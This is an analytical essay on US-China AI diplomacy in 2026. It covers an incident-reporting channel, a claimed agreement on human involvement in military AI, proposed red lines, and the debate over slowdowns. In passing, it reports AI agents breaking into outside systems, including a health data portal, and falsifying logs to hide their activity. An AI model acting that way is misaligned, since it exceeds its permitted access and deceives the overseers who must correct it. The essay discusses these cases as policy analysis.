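The channel could still require a sacrifice if using it meant giving away secrets, which depends on what counts as an "incident". Neither text defines the word. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained how serious an incident would have to be or what each side would tell the other. Almost two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

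Several specialists told VOA what might count as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished deliberate attacks using AI from accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research.

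These definitions give different answers for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

| Possible meaning of "incident" | Would the July attack count? | What a report would give away |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into computers in either country | Yes | Which defences the agent can defeat |
| Serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | Little that the victims don't already know |
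| Unexpected behaviour during AI research | Yes, and it would have counted even if the agents had never got out | How a leading laboratory's safeguards fail |

Under the second definition, the two governments would hardly ever use the channel and would give up almost nothing. The third would be the most useful for preventing a loss of control, because it includes failures that happen before anyone is hurt, but it would require the governments to reveal the most.

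None of the three clearly covers harm to other countries. According to VOA, Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal there. A rule about computers "in either country" would have given Washington no reason to tell Beijing, even though the same fault might have put Chinese hospitals at risk.

A government has reason to report an accident honestly when it expects silence to do it more harm. Suppose an American AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese company's network. Reporting the break-in would do the United States 10 units of harm by revealing what the agent can do. Silence would do no harm if China never noticed, but 50 units if China discovered the break-in and took it for an attack. Reporting is then worthwhile if the chance of discovery is above 20 percent. If the agent came from a secret military project and reporting would do 40 units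 of harm, the chance of discovery would have to be above 80 percent. The channel would therefore work worst for the military systems that a rival has most reason to worry about.

A government also has to know about an incident before it can report it. Triolo said that both countries would first need rules requiring their big AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Even a company may not know immediately what its systems have done. In the July attack, OpenAI's agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Domestic reporting rules would burden companies but would constrain the armed forces little, unless the rules also covered military laboratories.

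Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom VOA also quotes, thought the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He still thought the dialogue had some use as a confidence-building measure. The channel may build the most confidence when the victim is a large company, which would probably discover the break-in anyway.

### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

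Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements.

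According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should work together against its safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention military decisions. It attributes the view on AI to Xi, but says both sides agreed on a planned programme of joint work on their relations.

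The leaders put other things in writing that day. With President Putin, they issued a four-point declaration on reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons, printed in Global Times' *Full text* (2026). In the last point, they repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI. Perhaps the military understanding came up too late for anyone to draft a text, or perhaps the two sides had discussed a principle and Bessent made it sound more definite than it was. The dispute over the term "super intelligence" is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

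On the other hand, China had good reason to agree. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* reports that earlier in 2026 China's Defence Ministry criticised American military uses of AI and insisted that all relevant weapon systems "must be put under human control". Xi could have accepted everything Bessent described without changing China's public position. This makes Bessent's account more believable, but it also makes it less likely that China gave anything up.

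Taken literally, Bessent's first sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the Shenzhen understanding would include the Lima one and go far beyond it. But both governments put the Lima promise in writing, while only an American official has described the Shenzhen one.

### "Major" and "involved"

Bessent's first sentence is about *any* military decision, but his second is only about *major* actions. He used the narrower version again later in the interview, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

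Armed forces almost certainly don't accept the wider version. American and Chinese warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor might react too slowly. The software in these guns is much simpler than what people now call AI, but the time pressure would be the same with better software, and neither navy is likely to give up the automatic setting. The narrower version would hardly restrict anyone in 2026, since generals and political leaders already decide whether to begin a major operation.

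Between these extremes, much depends on what "involved" requires. Suppose an army sends 500 armed drones against 500 targets, and an officer needs 30 seconds for each decision.

| What the human must approve | Number of decisions | Time for one officer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole attack | 1 | 30 seconds |
| Each group of 50 targets | 10 | 5 minutes |
| Every target | 500 | 4 hours and 10 minutes |

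The army gives up nothing under the first rule, because somebody would have ordered the attack anyway, but it loses most of the benefit of a swarm under the third. Fifty officers could get through the list in five minutes, but only if the enemy failed to jam the drones' radio links.

Defining "major" would matter just as much. If it meant only the opening of a war or a strike on another country's territory, small raids by drones that choose their own targets would remain permitted, however many there were. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments have yet to decide which operations qualify and how much human participation is enough. Neither has said how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that people still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. Without such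 scenarios, it is hard to decide which operations should count as major or how much human participation to require.

A rival could also check "major" more easily than "involved". Everyone can see a major attack, but only people inside the attacker's command system can see whether a human approved it and how carefully, and a government could write the record afterwards. A precise definition of "major" would therefore be easier to enforce than one of "involved", although defining "involved" precisely would do more to keep people in control.

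Domestic legislation might make the American side of the understanding firmer. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgement in military uses of AI (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*), but Congress has not passed either. The Pentagon is still planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, and no official has suggested that the agreement in Shenzhen will change those plans.

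### "Nothing to do with competition"

The CNBC interviewer asked Bessent how the United States could cooperate with China on limiting military AI and still win the race. Bessent replied that these were two very different matters. He said of the race, "We must stay ahead," but said the promise about human involvement had "nothing to do with competition".

Bessent's remark comes close to defining a prohibition that requires giving up nothing, and he was the official in charge of the talks. But he was speaking to an American audience that worries about falling behind, so he had reason to play down any sacrifice. His remark is better evidence of how the administration wanted people to see the agreement than of what the agreement will require.

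Washington's policy on AI chips is more persuasive evidence. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so Bessent's department helped tighten chip controls in the same week that he announced the agreement on human involvement.

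The Trump administration evidently regards computing power as valuable to China, and it restricted that power without asking for China's consent. The principle it agreed on with China required neither country to give up any computing power. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes the Chinese economist Cui Fan, who thinks the United States wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. Trump's remarks fit this view. According to Frudd, he announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November and said at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins". He had also said he was open to reasonable rules, but not to any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

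More charitably, rivals can compete for the best technology and still agree not to use it in certain ways, as countries do when they race to build better missiles but give notice of test launches. The chip controls suggest that the promise about human involvement didn't require either government to give up anything it wanted, though they don't prove that the promise is meaningless.

### What the two governments declined

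If the sceptics are right, the two governments should also have refused any proposal that would have restricted their armed forces.

The talks on autonomous weapons fit this fairly well. Governments have held them in Geneva since 2014, under the convention that contains the protocols on glass fragments and blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a new rule. In 2018 China said it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. But it defined these narrowly, and one of its conditions was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, which hardly any army would want. The United States has resisted any binding treaty and prefers voluntary principles. Each government was thus willing to accept only language that did not restrict its drones.

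Military value explains less about the positions the two countries took at a series of summits on responsible military AI, which small groups of governments organised outside the United Nations. Both the United States and China endorsed a general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a declaration that included a sentence on keeping human control over nuclear weapons, but China did not. Two months later in Lima, China agreed to a sentence on the same subject with the United States, so it can't have refused in Seoul because it wanted to let AI launch its nuclear weapons.

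The wording may explain the difference. In Seoul, governments called for human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That would include the analysis behind an attack warning, for which armed forces may well want to use AI. In Lima, the two presidents mentioned only the decision itself. A military planner could object to the Seoul wording without objecting to the Lima statement.

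The forum may also have mattered. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that after the September 2026 summit a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman repeated that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. A summit organised by American allies does not fit that position. Trump, by contrast, opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA. In late 2025 the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, although it had itself promised to keep nuclear decisions under human control.

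Domestic politics is another explanation. Only about a third of the countries at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its declaration, and this time neither the United States nor China did. The United States had supported the process in Seoul 17 months earlier, but had since changed presidents. Its drones had probably become more valuable too, but the change of government is the simpler explanation for its reversal.

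These cases are too few to separate the explanations, especially since the wording and the forum usually changed together. A better test would be to put the Lima sentence to a vote in the General Assembly, unchanged. If the United States and China both voted for it, they had probably objected to the wording of the other texts. If either refused to support it, its objection would have to be to the forum or to something in its own politics, because the sentence would restrict its military no more than it did in Lima.

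## Should rivals settle for a few minimal prohibitions?

Washington and Beijing have so far accepted only statements about AI that leave their armed forces free to do what they already planned. Among people who worry about AI accidents, some want more promises of this kind, some would share technical knowledge first and seek promises later, and some would ask for real limits now. Critics of all these plans think bargaining with Beijing now would mainly help China catch up.

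### The case for modest lines

Thomas Greminger, a diplomat who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, writes in the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that "the bar for cooperation need not be high". He argues that no responsible country wants a catastrophe, so a shared sense of danger may be enough to bring rivals together. He supports a light global compact in which governments would agree on definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai on the May 2026 summit similarly valued a shared understanding of "bottom lines" and continued dialogue above any immediate breakthrough.

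In a student essay for China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), Charlie Andrade makes a more specific proposal. It has three red lines, adapted from the scientists' statement in Beijing: AI systems should not improve themselves without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks on their own. Developers would test each leading model against these lines before releasing it. Andrade wants governments to act while only about two dozen organisations in the two countries work at the frontier, few enough to summon individually. American tariffs on China largely failed because companies rerouted supply chains through countries such as Vietnam and Mexico, and AI rules could become just as easy to evade once powerful models that anyone can download are widespread.

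A ban on autonomous cyberattack would probably be neither modest nor non-intrusive, although Andrade describes the lines as both. They look modest only until someone defines "help" or "autonomous". Andrade would leave the definitions to technical bodies in the two countries, as in civil aviation, where engineers agreed how to measure a danger before governments agreed what to do about it. That could work for commercial models but might not for military ones, because aviation engineers didn't have to measure anything that air forces wanted to hide.

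### The case against bargaining with Beijing

Chris McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, doubts that many such lines exist. He wrote the article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, before the May summit. He calls the Lima statement on nuclear weapons sensible but probably "a class of one", because he sees no other military use of AI that both governments would willingly give up.

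McGuire thinks that Beijing worries more about falling behind than about terrorists with dangerous models, and that it treats safety talks as a way to get American technology. When the two governments held AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, he writes, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He adds that leading Chinese military strategists blame arms control concessions for weakening the Soviet Union, and that China has a poor record of keeping the arms control promises it makes.

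He gives no example of a broken promise, but a possible example is China's sale of missile technology to Pakistan. The United States imposed sanctions over it in 1993 because Beijing had promised to follow international export guidelines. China denied breaking its promise. But China has announced no nuclear test since it signed the test ban. This mixed record is a reason to want verification, but it doesn't show that China would break any agreement it signed.

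David Trachtenberg argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) that Russia and China want to displace the United States, so they won't accept meaningful limits on the nuclear forces that serve this aim. He adds that Americans who hope otherwise are likely to put off modernising their own arsenal.

McGuire would still hold a narrow dialogue on safety while closing the loopholes in American export controls, until the American lead grew from eight months to 18 or 24. China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would expect the Americans to catch it if it cheated. Similarly, the Soviet Union may have accepted limits on missile defence in 1972 mainly to stop a better American system.

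The plan requires China to bargain from weakness and the United States to accept limits while it is far ahead, and there is evidence that both would be reluctant. Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. They remember the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers made with China in the nineteenth century, and fear a deal that would lock China into second place. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian says she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer.

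President Trump's remarks after the September summit support Qian's point. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", close to what McGuire hoped for. Trump gave the lead as a reason not to "open it up" to China, and said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". McGuire could answer that Trump was exaggerating the lead, or that another president would use it differently. He also thinks it would be worse to let China catch up and hope it behaves, or to wait for an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Kitsch Liao seems to expect such a crisis, predicting in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that deadly AI mistakes will recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

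### Technical exchange first

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings Institution, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander think McGuire is wrong to treat the talks as a negotiation. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare methods for testing models and reducing risks, without trading concessions. Red lines might follow after a long period of building confidence. The agenda would cover hacking, weapons of mass destruction and unreliable models that could damage infrastructure. It would leave out export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China to stop releasing models for anyone to download.

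MacCarthy and Schonander see the Lima statement as a good example of this approach. Each government had its own reasons for keeping people in control of nuclear weapons, and they negotiated only when and how to say so. A sceptic would criticise the statement on nearly the same grounds.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did, and any binding agreement would be a bonus. Sheehan argues that the Americans can't take Chinese officials' word that they are testing for a certain danger, but that detailed talks often show whether anyone has seriously thought about the problem, because expertise is harder to fake than a signed promise.

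Sharing test methods could also help a rival build better weapons. Sheehan suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. On that basis, Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made its models 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable.

The main weakness of acting in parallel is that each government will take only the precautions that are worth taking alone. In the earlier example of a three-month safeguard, a state that acted alone would save 3 units and lose 5, so it would not adopt the safeguard. Technical exchange could change these numbers. If a government concluded from a rival's test results that an accident was twice as likely as it had thought, the safeguard would save 6 units and the government would use it without any agreement. A shared technique that cut the delay from three months to one might have the same effect, by reducing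 the loss from 5 units to about 1.7. But if each side would still lose more than it saved by adopting the safeguard alone, the two would still need a rule.

Experts outside government can also help rivals prepare for agreements. According to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), its long-running unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing has relied on mutual interest rather than trust and explored new problems before either government had settled its position.

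### Naming loss of control now

Shortly before Xi's visit in September, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed a much more direct conversation. American officials would begin with a technical briefing on the July attack on Hugging Face, take questions from the Chinese, and then ask outright whether China would discuss slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that people could keep control of it. The think tank also wanted an emergency line, a working group with a date for its next meeting, and a statement by both presidents on loss of control.

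The Center for American Progress also proposed that both countries publish their research on keeping AI under control. A country that hides its best technique makes it more likely that someone else will build a system nobody can control. The Center therefore thinks publishing might be worthwhile even if China published nothing.

The proposal relies on self-interest instead of trust. An AI system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the party probably sees a hurried American company as the most likely source of such a system. But the American government had already shown little interest. On 8 September, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The summit produced an incident channel, much like the proposed emergency line, but no agreement to slow down. Supporters can reply that asking does little harm, and that Bessent's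 reason would no longer apply if China agreed to pause.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes the demand much further. MIRI is an American organisation that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of AI training runs and tracked AI chips to check compliance. The proposal concedes that the political will for this doesn't exist yet, and that new ways of developing AI could make the limits less effective.

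The proposal takes up the argument of a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. If both governments believed this, they would lose nothing by giving up superintelligence itself, though they would still give up something useful by limiting training and letting inspectors track their chips. But neither government acts as if it believes the argument, so both would see the treaty as an enormous sacrifice. A few politicians are closer to MIRI's view. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat quoted by VOA, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says this "can't wait until 2027".

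### Would a slowdown freeze the American lead?

Chinese officials and state media were hostile when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for slower AI development. In the same essay he urged tighter restrictions on Chinese developers to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The state-owned China Daily compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reported that Chinese experts believe Americans who want to slow down and those who don't both aim to contain China.

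The worry is reasonable, even though state media have obvious reasons to raise it. Qian quotes Amodei as writing that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible". If both countries stopped where they were, China would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted.

Chinese opposition to a general slowdown doesn't rule out narrower limits. On the day of the China Daily editorial, an official Chinese standards body warned of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors, and said the technology might outrun human control. At a Hong Kong forum in December, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". But he would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI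 To Slow Down*. American companies are ahead, so such a rule would probably affect them first, which may make it easier for a Chinese adviser to support.

In late August, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV set conditions for serious talks, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Washington would have to prove that its own companies faced the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits, and the two sides would have to separate genuine security threats from technological competition. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already mostly met the first condition. For example, an Illinois law will require independent audits of the most advanced models from January 2028.

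MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements that advocates of strict limits find encouraging. The speakers give up nothing by making these statements, and the recent conduct of both governments is less encouraging. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy describes growing American sanctions and export controls. It also reports that a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. The center fears a cycle of retaliation that could undermine dialogue between the two countries.

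### Attention, precedent and time

Trachtenberg's fear that talks make a country neglect its own strength doesn't fit what has happened in AI so far. The United States tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. If anything, the talks have received too little attention. The two governments had scheduled another exchange for November, but Bessent and He Lifeng do not appear to have held one in Shenzhen, according to Free Press Journal.

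Past agreements support both sides of the debate over whether a weak rule blocks a stronger one. The 1899 ban on gas shells probably helped the stronger treaty of 1925, while the early treaty on biological weapons may have made it easier to put off a ban on chemical ones. A weak text does most harm when governments can use it to claim they have dealt with the problem. A minister might answer a demand for safety tests by citing the Lima statement, even though it does not address testing. That would be harder to do if the statement listed the questions it left open and set a date for returning to them.

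Time is the most serious problem for a gradual approach. McGuire writes that the hacking ability of AI models doubles every four months. The two governments went about 28 months between the Geneva talks and their next official dialogue, long enough at that rate for seven doublings, or a 128-fold increase. Confidence that takes years to build may therefore come too late. Sheehan admits that safety in parallel might not be enough.

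But a treaty that tracked every advanced chip would presumably take even longer to negotiate, whereas narrow statements are much quicker. The Geneva talks led to the Lima agreement only six months later, according to *China US launch AI dialogue*, a digest by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI. McGuire remembers those talks mainly for Chinese complaints, so even a bad meeting may have been somewhat useful. If speed matters most, governments could sign a narrow text soon and include a provision that makes it more demanding later.

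### Giving a costless text some force

The simplest addition is a shared definition of an AI accident. At the Hong Kong forum, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said China and the United States should agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. They might start with any case in which an AI agent breaks into outside computers and its developer fails to stop it within an hour. Neither government could later decide that an embarrassing event didn't count, but a clear definition would also limit what the other side could demand. China could refuse to treat commercial competition as a security threat, and the United States could keep chip controls out of the discussion. The Center for American Progress suggests starting with a narrow definition and widening it later, which would also help because any fixed threshold is likely to become outdated.

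Regular reviews would give rivals set times to consider widening a minimal agreement. They would take up officials' time and oblige a government that blocked a change to explain why. A rival might accept reviews because it could still refuse any particular change. If the agreement continues even when a review meeting fails, either side can neglect the reviews, as the parties to the Seabed Treaty eventually did. If it expires instead, a government that values the incident channel has a reason to attend. A rule that tightened automatically would be stronger, but few rivals would sign one at the start.

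A duty to report incidents would be a bigger sacrifice, because reports reveal what a country's AI can do. In the earlier example of a break-in, reporting did 10 units of harm and being discovered after staying silent did 50, so honesty was worthwhile when the chance of discovery was above 20 percent. A short form that left out how the agent got in might reduce the harm of reporting to 4 units, and the required chance of discovery to 8 percent. If silence also broke a written promise, discovery might do 80 units of harm, and the required chance would fall to 5 percent. Governments might accept such a duty for commercial systems, since the victims would often find out anyway. For a secret military agent, even a short report might do 40 units of harm, so the chance of discovery would have to be above 50 percent even with the written promise.

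Inspectors could practise on models that hold few secrets. Chinese developers let anyone download most of their models, so American and Chinese experts could test the same one separately and compare results. MacCarthy and Schonander consider the security of such models a good subject for joint work. Each side would reveal some of its test methods, and a bad result could hurt a Chinese company's sales. China would probably want an American model tested too, in line with the CCTV-linked account's demand for equal rules. As in Antarctica, the inspectors would learn little about how to examine a system its owner wants to hide. But they might find out whether their tests agree, and inspecting a secret model would be of little use if the tests didn't.

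Finally, governments could sign a rule that takes effect only when a certain capability appears. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes such a treaty, in which a network of government AI safety institutes, including China's, would judge whether a model was safe. The treaty would use control over computing power to make developers cooperate, with equal terms for both countries, instead of relying on American export controls.

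A clause that takes effect only if a specified danger appears would require countries to give up almost nothing when they sign. Suppose it would require each country to stop work worth 40 units if AI systems became able to spread across networks unaided. A government that saw a 5 percent chance of that happening would expect to lose 2 units, while one that saw a 50 percent chance would expect to lose 20 but would probably also fear the danger more. Governments that disagree about how fast AI will advance might therefore both sign, one because it expects the rule never to apply and the other because it wants protection.

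The clause would be hardest to uphold once the capability appeared. The early limits on bombing from the air failed once aircraft became useful, and a government that had thought the clause would never apply would have the strongest reason to leave. Developers might also avoid running the test that would stop their work, or fail to recognise that the capability had appeared. Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua, warned at the Hong Kong forum that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. The treaty would therefore need a fixed schedule of tests, and perhaps a rehearsal in which both countries stopped a large training run for a few days. The rehearsal would delay each country slightly and show whether either could tell that the other had really stopped.
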